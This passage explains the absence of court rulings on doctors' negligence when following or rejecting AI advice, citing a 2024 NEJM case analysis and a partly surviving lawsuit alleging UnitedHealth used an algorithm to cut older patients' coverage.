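No court appears to have published a ruling on whether a doctor was negligent for following or rejecting a modern AI system's advice. In a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University analysed 51 US cases in which software had contributed to physical injuries. Cases involving AI were so scarce that they reasoned mainly from cases about older software. Settlements may explain part of the lack of rulings, because a settled case doesn't produce one. Malpractice cases can also take years, and many of these AI systems came into wide use only recently.

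The closest disputes concern insurers. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed part of a lawsuit against UnitedHealth to proceed. The plaintiffs allege that the company used an algorithm to stop paying for older patients' care, although its insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make such decisions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The judge dismissed several other claims and did not rule on whether the allegations were true. The surviving claims are based on what the insurer promised its customers, so they would not settle how a court should judge a doctor treating a patient.
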